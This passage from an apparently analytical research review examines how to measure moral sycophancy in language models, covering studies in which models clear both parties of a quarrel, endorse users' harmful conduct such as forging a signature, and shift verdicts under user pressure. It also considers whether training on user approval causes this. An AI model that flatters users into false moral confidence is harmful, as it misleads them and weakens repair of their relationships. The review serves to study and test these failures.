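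Expressivism is harder to include in the average because it is a view about what people are doing when they make moral judgments, and it doesn't itself sort verdicts into right and wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in expressivism would have to supply a false approval rate from her own moral views, and she might give the same rate whether or not she was an expressivist. Lewis's theory creates a different problem, because any verdicts that depend on incommensurable values may be neither right nor wrong. She would need to leave those out or decide how to count them.

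The average also treats every error as equally serious. She may think that approving a cruel act that violates a stance-independent moral fact is far worse than approving something she would later reject on reflection, or she may think the opposite. To compare the harm from these errors, she would need a scale that applies to both views, and the false approval rates don't provide one.

For a developer, the separate estimates are often more useful than the 21%. If idealised approval is the standard, giving raters more information and time should reduce the 20%. If moral facts are stance-independent, the same measures might remove some of the 30% but would leave any mistakes that well-informed people still make.

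## Testing moral verdicts for approval-driven error without an answer key

Nobody has measured the false approval rates in that calculation, and nobody can measure them directly without an answer key for moral verdicts. Researchers can still look for signs of error by checking whether a model contradicts itself, departs from what most people think, or changes its verdict when someone pressures it without giving evidence.

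A contradiction is the strongest of these signs, because on nearly any view of morality it proves that one of the verdicts is wrong, though it doesn't show which one. Disagreement with the consensus points to a particular verdict, but it proves that verdict wrong only if the consensus is right. If a verdict changes under pressure, something other than the merits of the case is affecting it, but the verdict may still be correct before or after the change.

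Researchers mostly test moral verdicts by comparing them with other people's judgments, the method that requires the strongest assumptions. Of the 69 evaluations of models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert opinion. Only 28 tested consistency, and 10 checked whether a verdict was at least reasonable.

### Both sides of the same quarrel

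Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for contradictory moral verdicts on disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They started with 2,000 posts in which readers had voted that the poster was not in the wrong. GPT-4o selected those in which the other person clearly was, then rewrote each from that person's point of view. In one original post, someone asks whether it was wrong to turn off location sharing with a jealous girlfriend. In the rewritten version, the girlfriend asks whether she was wrong to want it left on.

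Eleven models judged both versions in each of the 1,591 pairs. They could answer only that the narrator was at fault or wasn't. On average, they found neither narrator at fault in 48% of pairs.

These contradictions set a lower limit on the models' error rate. If at least one person in each quarrel was at fault, every pair in which a model cleared both narrators contains at least one wrong verdict. Since each pair has two verdicts, if *s* is the share of such pairs, at least *s* / 2 of all the verdicts are wrong. With *s* at 48%, the error rate is at least 24%, regardless of which verdicts are wrong.

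| Model | Pairs in which it cleared both narrators | Lowest possible share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% each | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 34% |
| Average of all eleven | 48% | 24% |

The true share could be much higher, since the test misses consistent mistakes.

The calculation assumes that somebody was at fault. If two friends fall out over an honest misunderstanding, a model can clear both of them without making a mistake. The choice of posts guards against this, because the forum had cleared one person and GPT-4o had judged the other to be clearly in the wrong. But both are moral judgments, so the lower limit still depends on a moral premise, though a modest one, since it requires only that someone did wrong and doesn't specify who. If nobody was at fault in a share *f* of the pairs, the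 limit drops to (*s* − *f*) / 2, which is 19% when *f* is 10%.

The same selection makes the 24% a poor guide to other moral questions. If neither sibling did wrong in the dispute over the funeral, a model that cleared them both would be right. A random sample of quarrels would contain more cases like that, so contradictions there would be weaker evidence of error.

The calculation also assumes that both versions describe the same events. Wang (2026) checked the retold posts in a five-week project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, and found that 52% had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured contradiction rate by 13 percentage points. The same drop here would lower the average from 48% to 35% and the lower limit from 24% to 17.5%.

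The instructions for the retelling may have caused another problem. GPT-4o was instructed to replace the question "Am I the asshole?" with one about whether "this person" was the asshole for what they had done to the narrator. If GPT-4o followed this literally, both versions would ask about the same person, and a model that cleared that person twice would be consistent. In the retold posts that Cheng and colleagues print, the narrator asks about their own conduct, so this problem may be rare.

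### Why a model might clear both sides

*ELEPHANT* treats clearing both narrators as a form of sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both users requires inconsistent moral judgments. Even if value pluralism is right, those judgments are inconsistent when the model has the same facts both times. But each narrator gives only one side. A careful person might reasonably blame the brother after hearing only the sister's account, and clear him after hearing only his. One of those verdicts would be wrong about the quarrel, but because of missing information rather than a wish to please.

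Leniency is another possible cause. A model that ignores the details and clears 70% of narrators at random will clear both people in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, almost exactly the average that Cheng and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 cleared nearly everybody, which shows that such leniency occurs in practice.

If models cleared people mainly to flatter them, they should do it less when the person isn't the user. Cheng and colleagues tested this by rewriting the posts in the third person. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3-8B's share fell from 68% to 64%. For a larger Llama model, it rose from 67% to 68%. Most of the contradictions remained after the rewrite, which suggests that leniency or a tendency to accept whichever account the model has read explains a large share of them. The test doesn't rule out flattery,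 because a model might still treat the person in a third-person story as the user.

Preference data give some support to the idea that approval contributes. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers offered emotional validation more often than rejected ones (38% compared with 33%) and avoided direct guidance more often (58% compared with 54%). They were no more likely to accept the user's framing. These differences are small, though strong training can turn a small difference in reward into a large one in behaviour. The analysis also didn't examine the most relevant preference here, which is whether raters preferred answers that cleared the user of blame.

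### How people rate flattering advice

A separate study in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), measured people's reactions to sycophantic AI. It first compared eleven models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. On general questions, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's conduct 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

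The human baseline on the Reddit posts was 0% because Cheng and colleagues used only posts on which the forum had condemned the poster. Any disagreement with the forum could therefore only count as too much endorsement. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts is a share of the answers that took a clear side, not of all answers. A typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 acts.

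Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, 1,605 participants each imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The forum had judged the person whose role they took to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read either a reply that endorsed their conduct or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either flattered them or didn't.

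Flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. According to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants judged the flattering and non-flattering models to be equally objective.

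In the imagined disputes, this comes close to measuring false approval. If the forum was right, people gave higher ratings to the wrong verdict than to the right one. But a difference in average ratings doesn't show what share of wrong verdicts people would approve. The real quarrels had no outside judgment of who was at fault, and some of the flattered participants may have deserved the endorsement.

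The results also suggest that a user's approval is a poor check on moral advice, even when given later. An endorsement made participants surer they were right, so a user who looks back on the advice may approve of it because the advice itself strengthened her conviction.

Whether people approve of a reply depends partly on what researchers ask them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with a model. Sycophantic replies made participants more confident and less open-minded. Participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. A developer who asked them whether they felt supported would reward sycophancy, but might avoid this by asking whether the conversation had helped them think. With so few participants, the study is only weak evidence that better questions could reduce false approval.

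### Is the forum's verdict a key?

*ELEPHANT* is more cautious about the forum than its earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which called the top comment on each post "a proxy for ground truth". The 2026 version describes crowd judgments as a "pragmatic baseline" and leaves open how a model should ideally behave. It also notes that the forum reflects Western, particularly American, norms.

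The later description is better. Forum readers judge a stranger's conduct by their own moral views, so their verdict is also a form of approval or disapproval. It differs from the user's thumbs-up because there are many readers and they have nothing to gain from clearing her. Their verdict can expose errors that come from her stake in the answer, but not a mistaken conviction that most readers share, and they too have heard only one side.

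How much a departure from consensus proves depends on how often the consensus is wrong. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of the two is right whenever the model and the forum disagree. Let *d* be the share of cases in which they disagree and *e* the forum's own error rate. The model's error rate then lies between the difference of the two figures and their sum:

|*d* − *e*| ≤ model's error rate ≤ *d* + *e*

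The models endorsed 51% of the people whom the forum had condemned. If the forum was wrong about 10% of those people, the models were wrong about between 41% and 61%. If it was wrong about 40%, the range widens to between 11% and 91%, which is too wide to be of much use.

Someone who takes idealised approval as the standard could try to estimate *e* by counting how many readers change their minds when better informed. On the stance-independent view, though, that count wouldn't measure the forum's error rate. Snoswell and colleagues object more generally that many moral questions have several answers that reasonable people could accept. On such questions, a model that disagrees with the majority may not be mistaken.

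### Pressure that carries no evidence

Researchers can also ask for a verdict, then ask again after the user has stated an opinion. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on three versions of GPT-5.4, using invented, morally ambiguous scenarios. The models' ratings of the conduct shifted most consistently in the negative direction. When the user rated the conduct very positively, the models' ratings shifted only slightly or in the opposite direction. A tendency to agree with the user would, on its own, have shifted ratings as readily after praise as after blame, so something else must be involved, such as caution about approving doubtful conduct.

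However, even a bare opinion usually provides some evidence. If a sensible person thinks an act was wrong, that is some reason to believe it was. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate a reasonable response to an opinion from deference to the user by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion held by someone else.

Take an invented example. A model reads about an act and puts the chance that it was immoral at 40%. It also estimates how likely a further fact would be if the act was immoral (60%) and if it wasn't (20%). By Bayes' rule, learning the fact should raise the model's estimate to

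0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%

The researchers then tell the model the fact and ask for its new estimate in three ways. They attach no opinion, or say that a named third person believes the act was immoral, or have the user say so. Suppose the model answers 75%, 78% and 88%. The extra effect of the user is the change in log-odds between the last two answers:

ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 0.73

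The user's opinion also made the model less coherent. Its answer was 8 points from the Bayesian figure of 67% without the opinion and 21 points away with it. But sycophancy can reduce this kind of error by accident. If the model had first answered 50% and the user had moved it to 60%, its answer would have ended up closer to 67%.

Atwell and colleagues tested six models in this way. When the models gave a single direct estimate, the extra effect of the user was positive in all six, ranging from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. These shifts would move a model from 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. As in the example, the user's opinion generally increased the error of models that had already moved too far and reduced the error of models that hadn't moved far enough.

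Moral judgment was only one of three tasks, along with predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. The main results combine all three, so they don't show whether moral estimates moved more than the rest. The Bayesian test also detects incoherence rather than moral error, so a model that starts with a mistaken moral view and updates it perfectly will pass.

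The comparison with a third person makes uncertainty alone a less likely explanation. Uncertainty is a reason to take an opinion into account, but not to give the user's opinion more weight than that of someone who knows just as little. The users in these vignettes had no inside knowledge, but users in real quarrels often have some, so the sister's opinion of her brother might deserve more weight than a stranger's. A fair test on real quarrels would compare her opinion with that of someone who knows as much as she does, such as the third sibling.

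### Moral and factual questions side by side

The argument from checkable domains would be stronger if researchers had put moral and factual questions to the same models in the same way, and a few have tried. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. The models answered on a seven-point scale. Wang and Koch then reminded each model of its answer, showed it an argument for a different point on the scale and asked again.

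When an argument was for a position one or two points away, the models closed 30% to 50% of the distance, but they closed only 7% to 24% when the position was four or more points away. This effect of distance remained after Wang and Koch allowed for how persuasive each argument was, so it wasn't due to worse arguments for the distant positions.

Wang and Koch repeated the test on four of the models with factual questions that had two possible answers. They wrote 20 questions and kept 17, dropping those on which a model didn't already give the correct answer a probability of at least 70%. Distance had no significant effect in three of the four models, and Qwen-3.7-Max gave no extra weight to the positions argued for, whether near or far. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment.

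The factual questions differ from the dilemmas in other ways that could explain this. Wang and Koch kept only facts that the models already knew, but they couldn't keep only dilemmas that the models had got right. An argument for another view of promise-breaking may be a good one, whereas an argument for a false answer must contain a mistake. A halfway position is often the most sensible one on a dilemma but makes little sense on a question of fact. With 17 questions, a real effect could also easily fail to reach significance.

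The models look easier to move on moral questions, but this doesn't show that they make more moral errors, since some of the movement may have improved their views. Approval-seeking is also a doubtful explanation. The models gave more weight to an opinion when Wang and Koch presented it as their own earlier answer, and a wish to please the user wouldn't produce that effect. Petrov and colleagues saw the same effect with false theorems. Uncertainty is a better explanation, but perhaps an incomplete one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still moved towards nearby positions even though it gave the same answer to a dilemma about 98% of the time when asked repeatedly.

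Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, compared opinions with facts more simply. He had a user tell Llama-3-8B, a small older model, that cats are better than dogs, and in a separate conversation that dogs are better than cats. He did the same for both sides of 25 topics. On one topic, the model agreed 90% of the time with a user who said books are better than films, but usually disagreed with a user who preferred films. Testing only the first opinion would have made the model look sycophantic on this topic.

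The model agreed with both sides on five of the six topics that were purely matters of taste, but it agreed with plain falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. This contrast doesn't show a higher error rate outside factual matters, because agreeing with both cat lovers and dog lovers is polite rather than mistaken. The model also agreed with both sides of a common misconception about sugar, so the difference isn't simply between facts and opinions. The model may have lacked a firm view on both the misconception and the matters of taste.

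The model agreed 73% of the time with one view of whether zoos are ethical and 87% of the time with the opposite view, much as it did on matters of taste. Buchan had also found that he could make the model less agreeable by altering its internal activity. This nearly eliminated agreement on matters of taste but reduced it by only 24% on zoos, compared with the 72% predicted from his earlier results. He suggests that training may have given the model a value that looks like sycophancy from the outside but works differently. One topic isn't enough to establish this, and his prompt, which asked the model to talk like a friend, probably encouraged agreement on everything.

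Neither comparison shows that moral error is larger than factual error. Both are compatible with a simpler explanation: models yield more on questions they are less sure about, and researchers have mostly compared open moral questions with settled facts.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether approval causes extra moral error, researchers would have to vary approval and hold the other causes constant. They could make three copies of a model before preference training, then train all three on the same answers for the same number of steps. For the first copy, people would rate answers about their own quarrels. For the second, strangers would rate those answers. For the third, a coin toss would pick the preferred answer.

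The test questions would be quarrels that none of the copies had seen. In half of them, the parties would disagree about who was at fault, and in the other half about a fact that a record settles, such as whether the brother had repaid a loan. The researchers would withhold the record and use it as an answer key. They would pair each moral quarrel with an equally doubtful factual one, measuring doubt by how evenly the original model's answers split.

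Each quarrel would have a short version, with one person's account, and a full version, with both. Either person could be the asker. The model would judge whether the asker was in the right and, in a separate conversation, whether the other person was. The second question distinguishes leniency from siding with the asker, because a lenient model clears both people, while a model that sides with the asker blames the other person.

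| Cause of contradictions | When the model reads both accounts | When moral and factual questions are equally doubtful | When askers' ratings replace coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on askers' approval | They remain | Moral questions may still produce more | They increase and favour the asker |
| Plain uncertainty | Many remain, but they don't favour the asker | Both kinds produce about the same number | They change little |
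| Missing knowledge | Most disappear | Both kinds produce about the same number, if each account leaves out as much | They change little |

Approval and uncertainty may both contribute to the error, and they interact. Under the reweighting formula for preference training, the same reward for agreement raises the probability of agreeing by more percentage points when the model was undecided, so researchers should compare changes in log-odds instead. Approval would be a special problem for morality only if the log-odds of agreeing rose more on moral disputes than on equally uncertain factual ones.

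Comparing the copy trained by askers with the copy trained by strangers would show how much of the error comes from raters having a stake in the verdict. If the strangers' copy gave fewer contradictory verdicts but favored one principle more heavily, such as that richer siblings should pay more, then training by strangers would have replaced flattery with the strangers' own convictions.

The experiment could also put limits on the false approval rate for moral verdicts. Suppose the model clears both parties in 100 moral quarrels, and exactly one party was at fault in each. Then 100 of its 200 verdicts are wrong. Each party reads the verdict that cleared them and approves or rejects it. In 60 quarrels both approve, in 25 only one does, and in 15 neither does.

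Where both approved, one of them must have approved the wrong verdict, so people approved at least 60 of the 100 wrong verdicts. Where neither approved, the wrong verdict was rejected. In the remaining 25 quarrels, the one approved verdict may have been right or wrong. The false approval rate is therefore between 60% and 85%, and nobody had to decide who was at fault in any quarrel to calculate it.

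Researchers could calculate the same limits for the factual quarrels and use the records to see where the true rate fell. If the limits for factual quarrels were 30% and 45%, the rate of false approval would be higher for the moral ones, whichever siblings were in the wrong. The comparison would cover only quarrels in which the model contradicted itself, so it would miss any mistaken principle that the model applied equally to brother and sister.
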